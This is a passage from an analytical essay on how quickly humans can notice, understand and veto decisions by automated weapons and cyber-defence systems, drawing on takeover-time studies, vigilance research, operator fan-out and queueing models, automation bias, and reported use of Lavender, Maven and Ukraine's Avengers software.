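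Those five are likely to be the cases in which the software was confidently wrong. A confidence score usually comes from the same model as the decision, so whatever caused the error about the target may also have inflated the score. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that targeting software moved to an unfamiliar environment can produce confident but wrong outputs, and that neither operators nor current systems consistently catch them in real time. Raising the confidence level at which the system acts without review would still miss the errors with the highest scores, and lowering it would let more errors through.

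Catching these errors requires a separate check, such as another type of sensor or a person who reviews a random sample of unflagged decisions. In the example, reviewing 5% of those decisions would give about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five errors. Over weeks, such reviews could reveal a pattern, but they would rarely stop a particular shot.

### Cyber operations, where nothing announces the act

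Software must infer a network intrusion from traces such as an unusual login, most of which have innocent explanations, because an intruder produces no explosion or radar track. Oktenli makes the related point that, in autonomous operations generally, each step may look permissible even when the sequence is harmful, so a system that checks each action separately can miss the harm.

The best-known figures for the resulting delay come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median "dwell time" of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is present before detection (SecurityWeek, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that attackers install on network equipment, averaged 393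 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they detect an intrusion this late, they may be unable to establish how the attacker got in.

The organisation found the first evidence of an intrusion itself in 52% of cases, an outsider reported it in 34%, and the attacker revealed it in 14%. Attackers who want a ransom have a reason to announce themselves. The median time to discovery was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider did, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

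These figures measure time to detection. Time to awareness may be much longer, because defenders still have to understand what the intruder has done. The figures also cover only the cases that Mandiant investigated. They leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which makes the median look shorter, and those that organisations stopped without Mandiant's help, which probably makes it look longer. Mandiant attributes the rise since 2024 largely to more cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers infiltrating companies, so defenders did not necessarily become slower.

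Some attacks now move much faster than this. Often one criminal group breaks in and another steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The damage may come much later, but defenders have lost a period in which they could deal with a minor intrusion before a more dangerous group arrived. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority. This lowers the threshold for urgent attention and could overwhelm a team that already receives too many alerts.

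A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues for letting machines respond by themselves. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projected one minute by 2028. AI tools can now find a flaw and write a repair, but the repair often waits for a person to review it. The article argues that defenders can lose because of this delay if attackers do not wait. A reviewer who cannot really check the machine's work slows the defence without making it safer. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) also urges using AI to contain threats at machine speed, though the company sells security products.

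The argument for automatic action is strong when the action is small and reversible, such as isolating one office computer. It is weaker where false alarms do serious harm. If only 1% of alerts are real, a system that automatically disconnects every suspicious machine will cut off about 99 healthy machines for each compromised one, and an attacker could trigger it to shut down a hospital or a radar network. The Cipher Brief article acknowledges that reversible and irreversible actions need different rules, and treats autonomous lethal force as a harder case than cyber defence.

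Removing human review saves only the time between an alert and the response. In an intrusion that goes unnoticed for 14 days, most of the delay comes before there is an alert to review. Automation shortens that delay only if it detects intrusions that existing systems miss, without overwhelming defenders with more false alarms.

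## How long a supervisor takes to notice and understand

Once an alert appears, the supervisor has to look at it and work out what it means. In experiments, people can look up and touch a control within a few seconds, but they often take longer to understand an unfamiliar scene.

### Reacting to a signal

A person who is waiting for a light, and only has to press a button when it comes on, takes about a quarter of a second. Choosing between several responses takes longer. Psychologists describe the increase with Hick's law:

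reaction time = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

where n is the number of equally likely signals, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. If b is 0.15 seconds, a typical laboratory value, going from one possible signal to seven adds only 0.3 seconds.

Moving a hand or foot adds more time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people in an automated car braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. Such figures are a lower limit for a weapon's supervisor, because the participants knew which signal to expect and what to do when it appeared.

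### Waiting for a rare signal

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed targets late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face, one step per second. Twelve times every half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. Over the next hour, the share rose only to 28%.

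This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. In a 1974 review, Warren Teichner concluded that at least half of it happens within the first 15 minutes, so shorter shifts can only partly prevent it. Part of the fall may come from watchers raising their threshold for reporting a signal, but Judi See and colleagues found in a 1995 meta-analysis that the ability to tell signals from non-signals, measured as d′, also declines in many tasks. The size of the decline depends on features of the task, such as how fast events arrive and whether the watcher has to compare them with something in memory.

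After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence branch asked how to get crews to be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory investigated, considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor an automated system to stay highly vigilant for long. Mackworth's results support him, although the tasks differ. Patriot crews have alarms and colleagues, which Mackworth's watchers lacked. But a crew may wait months for a real attack, while the watchers had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert.

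A loud alarm solves much of this problem when software can detect the event, but it doesn't help when the software is wrong. If an air-defense battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the alarm warns of a missile, and the supervisor has to find the mistake in a display that looks much as it would in a real attack.

### From seeing to understanding

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor sees a symbol moving towards the base, concludes that it is a returning aircraft with a broken transponder, and expects it to turn towards the runway.

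Perception takes time because the eye sees detail in only a small area, so several objects require several glances. Comprehension requires combining what is on the screen with other knowledge, such as the flight schedule. Projection usually requires seeing how things change, because a single glance at an object shows where it is but not how fast it is moving. The levels can overlap, and an expert may recognise a familiar pattern almost at once.

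People who only watch an automated process often understand it less well than those who operate it. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task and then made the automation fail. Participants who had relied on it more had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide what to do. They perceived the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

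Evidence from driving is mixed. In an experiment by Leo Gugerty, people remembered dangerous cars better when they were driving than when they were passengers. Andrew Mackenzie and Julie Harris found that people detected hazards more slowly while driving than while watching a video, presumably because driving takes up attention. Watching can therefore have an advantage if the person pays attention. But Louw et al. point out that drivers of automated cars often turn to something else and then have to catch up on what they missed.

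### Drivers taking back control

The best measurements of people taking back a task from a machine come from studies of automated cars. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. The car then sounds an alert, for instance because a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and researchers time how long the person takes to brake or steer.

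Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers' times vary more than these averages, because drivers within each condition also differ.

The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. They probably could have acted much sooner but saw no reason to hurry. The same is true of the 26 drivers in an experiment reported in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), who took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. In urgent situations, the meta-analysis average was 2.25 seconds.

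Even the urgent figure may be too favourable. The averages exclude drivers who never reacted, because they have no takeover time. Many participants also took over several times in one session, and within the same study people were about a second faster on their second takeover. A quick response can also be a bad one, since some drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

The slowest drivers matter most for safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. In one condition it lists, young drivers in heavy traffic took 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. If these times are log-normally distributed, as such data often are, about 1 driver in 100 would need more than 7 seconds.

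The review compares how long drivers took to take over with how much warning researchers recommended giving them, though it does not calculate a new overall average. Recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Across the studies with usable figures, drivers took over after an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer. Drivers need some of this extra time to steer or brake and some to understand what they are avoiding.

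### The time to understand the scene

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat. After each clip, participants rebuilt the scene from above by placing the surrounding cars and marking each as faster, slower or equally fast.

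Participants knew which lane the cars were in about as well after 3 seconds as after 20. They did not get clearly better at counting the cars after 7 seconds, or at placing them after about 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

The speed judgments took so long partly because the differences were small, at most 2.5 metres per second between the participant's car and the others. If an observer can judge a car's distance to within 5 metres, the change in distance between two glances is uncertain by about 7 metres (√(5² + 5²)). When the glances are 2 seconds apart, the relative speed is uncertain by 3.5 metres per second, which is more than the largest difference between the cars. When they are 10 seconds apart, the uncertainty falls to 0.7 metres per second. People presumably need less time to notice something approaching very fast.

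Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who felt they had too little time did not do clearly worse than the others. A supervisor's confidence may therefore be weak evidence of understanding.

*The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness* (Tan and Zhang, 2022) reports still longer times. Thirty people played a mobile game in a simulated automated car until it asked them to take over before a motorway exit. The warning came between 6 and 60 seconds ahead, and they chose when to respond. Their awareness at the moment they took over improved with longer warnings and levelled off at 16 to 30 seconds. They may have kept playing for part of that time, so the result does not show that they needed to watch the road for 16 seconds.

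The table compares these results with a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, which timed the first movements after an alert.

| What people had to do | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Look up from another task | 0.5 s on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 s on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Check a mirror | about 3 s on average | Gold and colleagues |
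| Brake, steer or press a button to take over | 2.72 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Count the surrounding cars | little gain after 7 s of viewing | Lu and colleagues |
| Place the cars | little gain after 12 s of viewing | Lu and colleagues |
| Judge relative speeds | still improving at 20 s of viewing | Lu and colleagues |
| Understand the scene before an exit | little gain beyond 16 to 30 s of warning | Tan and Zhang |

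Drivers therefore often have their hands on the wheel before they know what is around them. An operator can likewise press "abort" or "approve" before understanding the situation.

### Three seconds and seven seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a five-second minimum for many lethal decisions, a figure it bases partly on driving research. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik writes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that further time helps less. She does not name the studies, but her numbers most closely match those of Lu and colleagues.

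That experiment gives some support to a lower limit. Participants did badly after one second and considerably better after three, but it tested no duration in between, so the limit could just as well be two seconds. In a small pilot study, seven people stopped the clip when they felt they could safely take over. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 seconds were generally enough, but these times measure only how ready people felt.

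A later experiment, *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), tested decisions as well. Its 32 participants watched similar clips, some with a stationary car ahead, and chose between swerving left, swerving right, only braking and leaving the car in control. They often chose wrongly after one second of viewing. After three to nine seconds, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75–80% when there was one.

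Watching for more than three seconds hardly improved the decisions, but this may be because the cars that blocked an escape route became an obvious problem only near the end of each clip, however long it was. Some people also decided correctly without being able to describe the scene fully. When cars on both sides made braking the only correct choice, 24% of those who chose it left out the car on the left when they rebuilt the scene. They may have forgotten it, or braked as a precaution.

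The seven-second figure is right for counting cars but too low for judging their speeds. In another experiment, Siby Samuel and colleagues found that drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to match people who had been driving all along at spotting a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. Tan and Zhang suggest that drivers may need more warning for moving hazards.

Participants in the clip experiments were already looking at the screen when the scene appeared, and in the 2020 experiment they took another 2.1 seconds on average to choose an answer after viewing it. Adding this time and half a second to look up brings even a three-second viewing to about 5.6 seconds. This total combines different experiments and is only a rough guide, but it suggests that five seconds is a tight limit even for a simple choice.

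### Where the comparison with drivers fails

The air-defence operator has some advantages, being trained, on duty and at the controls instead of reading with a phone in hand. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover times in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared. The computer also displays each object's speed, height and course, so the operator doesn't have to estimate speeds by eye.

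Figures from real cars suggest how much being on duty might help. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers, reported by four manufacturers, that took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. They treat the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators, but it could also be that the people in these cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. The figure measures how quickly they took control, not how well they understood the situation.

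Other differences make the operator's task harder. A driver who looks up sees the obstacle itself, whereas an operator sees a symbol that a computer has labelled, perhaps wrongly. Checking the label may require a call to another unit or a search through other data. Unlike a driver, the operator may also face an enemy who uses decoys or jamming to make the display misleading.

The car in these experiments usually alerts the driver because it has detected a situation it can't handle, but a weapon that misidentifies an aircraft gives no such warning. Drivers can also brake, which is fairly safe because it reduces the force of most collisions, whereas an operator who holds fire may save a friendly aircraft or let a missile through.

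Danger can also narrow attention. At the end of the one-second clips in the 2020 experiment, 48% of participants were looking at the rear-view mirror if there was no hazard, but only 10% if a stationary car was ahead. Lu and colleagues compare this with witnesses of a crime who look at the weapon and miss other details. With longer clips, the hazard made little difference to overall awareness. But these participants were safe in a laboratory, and a crew under fire might need longer to look away from the threat.

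Few comparable timings exist for military operators. ARI cites combat identification research in which people identified targets significantly less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. The group treats ten seconds as the longest delay at which updates are still useful. This research concerns operators with outdated information, so it does not show how long they need to understand current information.

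In his account of Patriot crews, Hawley reports that operators whom automation has removed from active control detect abnormal situations more slowly and take longer to respond. The effect is in the same direction as in the laboratory experiments. Hawley does not give times in seconds, so the time a Patriot operator needs cannot be estimated from his account.

### What better displays and training can do

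Better equipment and more practice both help when people are slow, but the measured gains are mostly in how soon they act.

In the few studies that directly compared types of alert, drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner when the alert used sound or vibration than when it was only visual. More elaborate alerts had less effect. Telling drivers where the hazard was did not shorten the average time to take control, although it may have helped them respond better.

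*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links displays projected into the driver's line of sight to 14.8% shorter takeover times. That would cut an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds by 0.4 seconds. The review links having any alert to a 64.7% reduction, whereas Zhang and colleagues found an average saving of 0.58 seconds, or roughly a fifth of the usual time. The benefit of an alert probably depends on how visible the hazard is without one.

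Practice has a larger effect than most display changes, although some of the one-second gain between the first and second takeovers may come from people learning to expect a takeover. In the 2017 clip experiment, people who drove more often judged distances and speeds better. Experience may help people see a meaningful pattern where a novice sees separate objects. Chess experts, for example, remember positions from real games much better than random arrangements of pieces.

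Saving a second would help the crew in the earlier example, which had only two seconds to approve a shot, but the crew still could not understand the scene in time if it takes seven seconds to grasp. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up quick judgments based on rules of thumb, up to a point, but not deliberation. If so, training helps most in situations that resemble the exercises. Hawley reports something similar from tests of Patriot software, where crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

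Before 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system and carry out fixed drills, and it had reduced both training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War. It later added exercises based on the shootdowns and taught operators to question the system's identifications. But in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short, and he thought that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew was in effect fully automatic.

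The Army Research Laboratory also tried a different kind of training, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Expert operators coached members of a working Patriot unit through repeated, deliberate practice. Hawley called the results positive but gave no figures for speed or accuracy. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. He also wrote that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but that the Army's personnel system often moves them to another job before then.

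The laboratory's team also helped introduce a control setting called Weapon Safe, which stops Patriot from engaging a target until an operator consents. The setting prevents a launch while the operator is still working out what the target is, though it does not help the operator understand the screen sooner.

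## Supervising many systems and approving many targets

Drivers in the takeover experiments had one car to watch, but a military operator may have to supervise several drones or review a long list of targets that software has recommended. Each drone or target may have to wait until the operator has finished with another. This wait adds to the time the operator needs to notice, understand and decide.

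### How many machines one person can handle

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. The measure comes from robotics, where Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to judge how much of a user's attention a robot takes up. The usual formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise six drones. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator spends a minute on each of the other five.

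This works only if the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

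In the example, an average wait of one minute cuts the fan-out from 6 to 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Accounting for this waiting lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused 63% of the waiting in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Even in the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36%.

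One aid that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes seems to have backfired. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are tentative. Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit, and *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots people can handle. One reason is that operators have to guess how long a robot can work alone, and may guess wrong.

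Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier simulator experiments and listed the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each:

| What the software did, besides keeping the vehicle stable | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 |
| Helped with either navigation or the mission | 2 |
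| Proposed routes and actions, mostly for the person to approve | 4–5 |
| Navigated by itself, leaving the person only high-level mission decisions | 8–12 |

In most of these experiments, expert observers judged what counted as effective. In a later model that also accounted for delays and missed targets, performance was best with two to four armed drones and much worse beyond about five.

One person can supervise many more machines without dealing with each one separately. In field exercises at US Army training sites, one commander directed a swarm of 100 air and ground robots, as Adams, Hamell and Walker reported in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise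 a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. The exercises show that a person can direct a hundred robots as a group, but they don't show that the same person could judge a hundred targets.

The number of machines may also change suddenly, for instance when an attack begins. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When eight or more were added at once, participants were less accurate than when the number stayed the same. A limit measured with a constant number of drones may therefore be too high for a crew that suddenly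 has many more to supervise.

Practice has been more cautious than the experiments. According to *GURU* (2026), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA described at least one operator per drone as the military norm in 2019, and US civil rules still forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. An operator with several drones also has to plan for those that lose contact and can't be supervised.

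### The queue

Requests for a decision form a queue even if the operator is fast enough on average, because they do not arrive evenly. Suppose that software recommends targets at random moments and that an operator needs 20 seconds on average to review each one, sometimes more and sometimes less. The operator can then complete three reviews a minute. In the simplest model of such a queue, where review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from arrival to decision is

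average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the operator can complete per minute and λ the number of items that arrive per minute.

| Items per minute | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time to a decision | Items that take more than 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1 minute | 5% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 41% |
| 2.9 | 97% | 10 minutes | 74% |

Increasing the arrival rate from 2 items a minute to 2.9, a rise of less than half, makes the average delay ten times as long, because a nearly fully occupied operator has little spare time to clear the backlog after several items arrive together. At 2.9 items a minute, the long delays would take many hours to build up from an empty queue, so a short raid might end first.

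The model is optimistic in assuming that the operator works equally well at any load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the model, the operator reaches 70% at 2.1 items a minute.

An operator who averages 20 seconds per review can clear three items a minute, so the backlog keeps growing if items arrive faster than that. At four a minute, an item that arrives after an hour waits 20 minutes for its review to begin. By then a vehicle may have driven away, or civilians may have walked into the area. At this rate, the operator would have to cut the average review to 12 seconds to keep the average time to a decision at one minute.

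When operators review more recommendations in less time each, errors can rise faster than volume, because more wrong recommendations arrive and a smaller share of them is caught. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong, that a 20-second review catches 60% of the wrong ones and that a 12-second review catches 30% (all invented figures). At two recommendations a minute with the longer review, 12 wrong ones arrive each hour and about 5 get through. At four a minute with the shorter review, 24 arrive and about 17 get through, more than three times as many.

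A backlog is even more dangerous when the supervisor has only a veto, because the machine acts unless someone stops it. If six actions a minute each need a 20-second check, one person can check at most three, and at least half go ahead without review.

When items arrive at 2.9 a minute, adding a second reviewer to the queue would reduce the average time to a decision from ten minutes to 26 seconds. At four items a minute, which overwhelms one person, two reviewers would take an average of 36 seconds. A military can also have the software recommend fewer targets.

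### Accepting the machine's answer

An operator can clear a queue of targets most quickly by agreeing with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. An operator makes the first kind of error by overlooking an approaching drone because no alarm sounded, and the second by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher.

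In 2004, Cummings found that people using decision support in time-critical military tasks were likely to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system was unreliable. Her 2007 review with Bruni and colleagues describes a similar result from another laboratory, where operators supervised four to eight armed drones that proposed their own plans. The proposals were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. With more automation, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

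The review also bears on whether a person should approve each action or only be able to veto it. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, people supervising up to four drones performed better and were more aware of the situation when they had to approve actions. But Cummings and Mitchell found in 2006 that a veto could improve performance in scheduling tasks. Approval keeps people involved but gives them more to do, which could become a disadvantage when they supervise many drones.

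Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran what is probably the largest experiment on the subject, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced.

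Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers about half as often (6.5% versus 11.6%). They did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of recommendations) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Among the civilians, the two rates were almost equal.

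The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials on the easier pictures, where they could check the advice themselves. The 1,592 trials probably include many in which the advice was correct or matched the first answer. If so, 9% understates how often people gave in when wrong advice contradicted their first answer.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians and suggest that their training may be the reason. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets were also answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, so their results are weak evidence of how a tired officer would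 handle the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift.

More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This matters because an accurate system can become inaccurate when conditions change. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston and may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators could learn to trust a targeting system in one campaign and keep trusting it in the next, where it makes more mistakes.

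Drawing on Romeo and Conti's review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Kahn and colleagues conclude that the most effective remedies for automation bias are designs that get people to verify the output independently. But an operator with a growing queue is likely to skip independent checks. Explanations from the software can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

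### Rejecting correct advice

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Most of the alarms that the students ignored in the simulated chemical plant were false, but some were true. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because its crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system before shooting down the Iranian airliner.

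The two errors can occur together. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer might therefore look less carefully at a confident recommendation and still override it for a poor reason.

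In the fact-checking task, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases together with its prediction. Using this policy to approve targets would shorten the queue considerably, but nobody would review the software's confident errors. The policy suits fact-checking better than lethal force because a wrong label on an article can be corrected the next day.

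### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known report of very short reviews concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, which published their accounts in 2024. The officers said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the military approved its wide use after a sample check found it 90% accurate.

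One officer said they spent 20 seconds on each target, for dozens of targets a day, and contributed nothing beyond a "stamp of approval". Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* repeats reports that the check in practice meant confirming the person was male. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on the list. That figure is an extrapolation, not a count of people attacked, and the testimony does not establish that Lavender caused any particular strike.

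The Israeli military rejects this account. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since the military's statement describes what the rules require and the officer described what happened in practice. Neither side has published logs of how long reviews took.

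Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second figure. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they write that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were likely wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

Going by the officer's own numbers, the queue probably did not force such short reviews, since even 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. Other duties may have filled the rest of the day, but another source told +972 that low-ranking militants were not worth much time and that the system's margin of error was accepted. This fits Kahn and colleagues' explanation. Commanders who have already accepted that one name in ten may be wrong have little reason to demand a careful review. On this evidence, the 20 seconds look more like a decision about how much care a target deserved than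 a limit on how fast people can work. This does not settle whether such an approval legally counts as a human judgment.

Another Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other objects as targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, half of which were attacked, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. These figures show how much faster the military could find targets, but not how long anyone spent checking them.

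### Maven in the war against Iran

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information for a decision within minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that an executive of Palantir, which built Maven, has called it "instrumental" to the American war effort, though Palantir has an interest in saying so.

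None of these figures measures how long people spent reviewing a target. If software assembles a target file in five minutes instead of five hours, a commander could use the saved time to study the file or to approve more strikes. The number of targets suggests that the United States used at least some of that time for more strikes. The smaller staff may also have lacked people who would have noticed a mistake while preparing the file by hand, but testing that inference would require records of rejected and corrected targets.

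### Ukraine's 12,000 detections a week

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and people validate the targets it suggests. Ukrainian officials say the software filters information for human judgment and does not replace it. The article's author warns that exhausted analysts may end up rubber-stamping the results, but this is an inference from the volume, since the article gives no review times or error rates for Avengers.

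The volume alone does not make careful review impossible. Checking 12,000 items for 20 seconds each takes about 67 hours, less than two people's work in a 40-hour week. At five minutes each, it takes 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. These estimates assume that detections arrive evenly and that people work without pause, so more people would be needed in practice, especially during an offensive.

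Twenty-five analysts are a significant commitment for Ukraine's army, which is short of people. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian frontline units operate at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. This shortage gives the army a strong reason to assign each reviewer more targets, and its reviewers are probably more tired than the participants in any of the experiments.

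## How warnings travel up the chain of command and stop orders travel back

Operators can act on what they see on their own screens, but a commander elsewhere first has to hear about the engagement, and the order then has to get back to the weapon. Most of the delay comes from the people who pass the messages on, since the signals themselves take almost no time. A radio message crosses 100 km in a third of a millisecond, and a relay through a geostationary satellite, almost 36,000 km up, takes about a quarter of a second.

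### Reporting to the national command centre

American units report urgent incidents through a system called OPREP-3. If an event is of national-level interest, the report carries the flag word PINNACLE and goes to the National Military Command Center, which serves the country's top military and civilian leaders. A friendly-fire shootdown like that by the USS Gettysburg in 2024 would probably qualify. Less important events go to the headquarters of the unit's own service. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Operations Event/Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2013) gives these time limits:

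| Report | Recipient | First voice report | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINNACLE | National Military Command Center | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Navy Blue | Navy | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Beeline or Homeline | Air Force | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Serious Incident Report | Marine Corps | 30 minutes | 6 hours |

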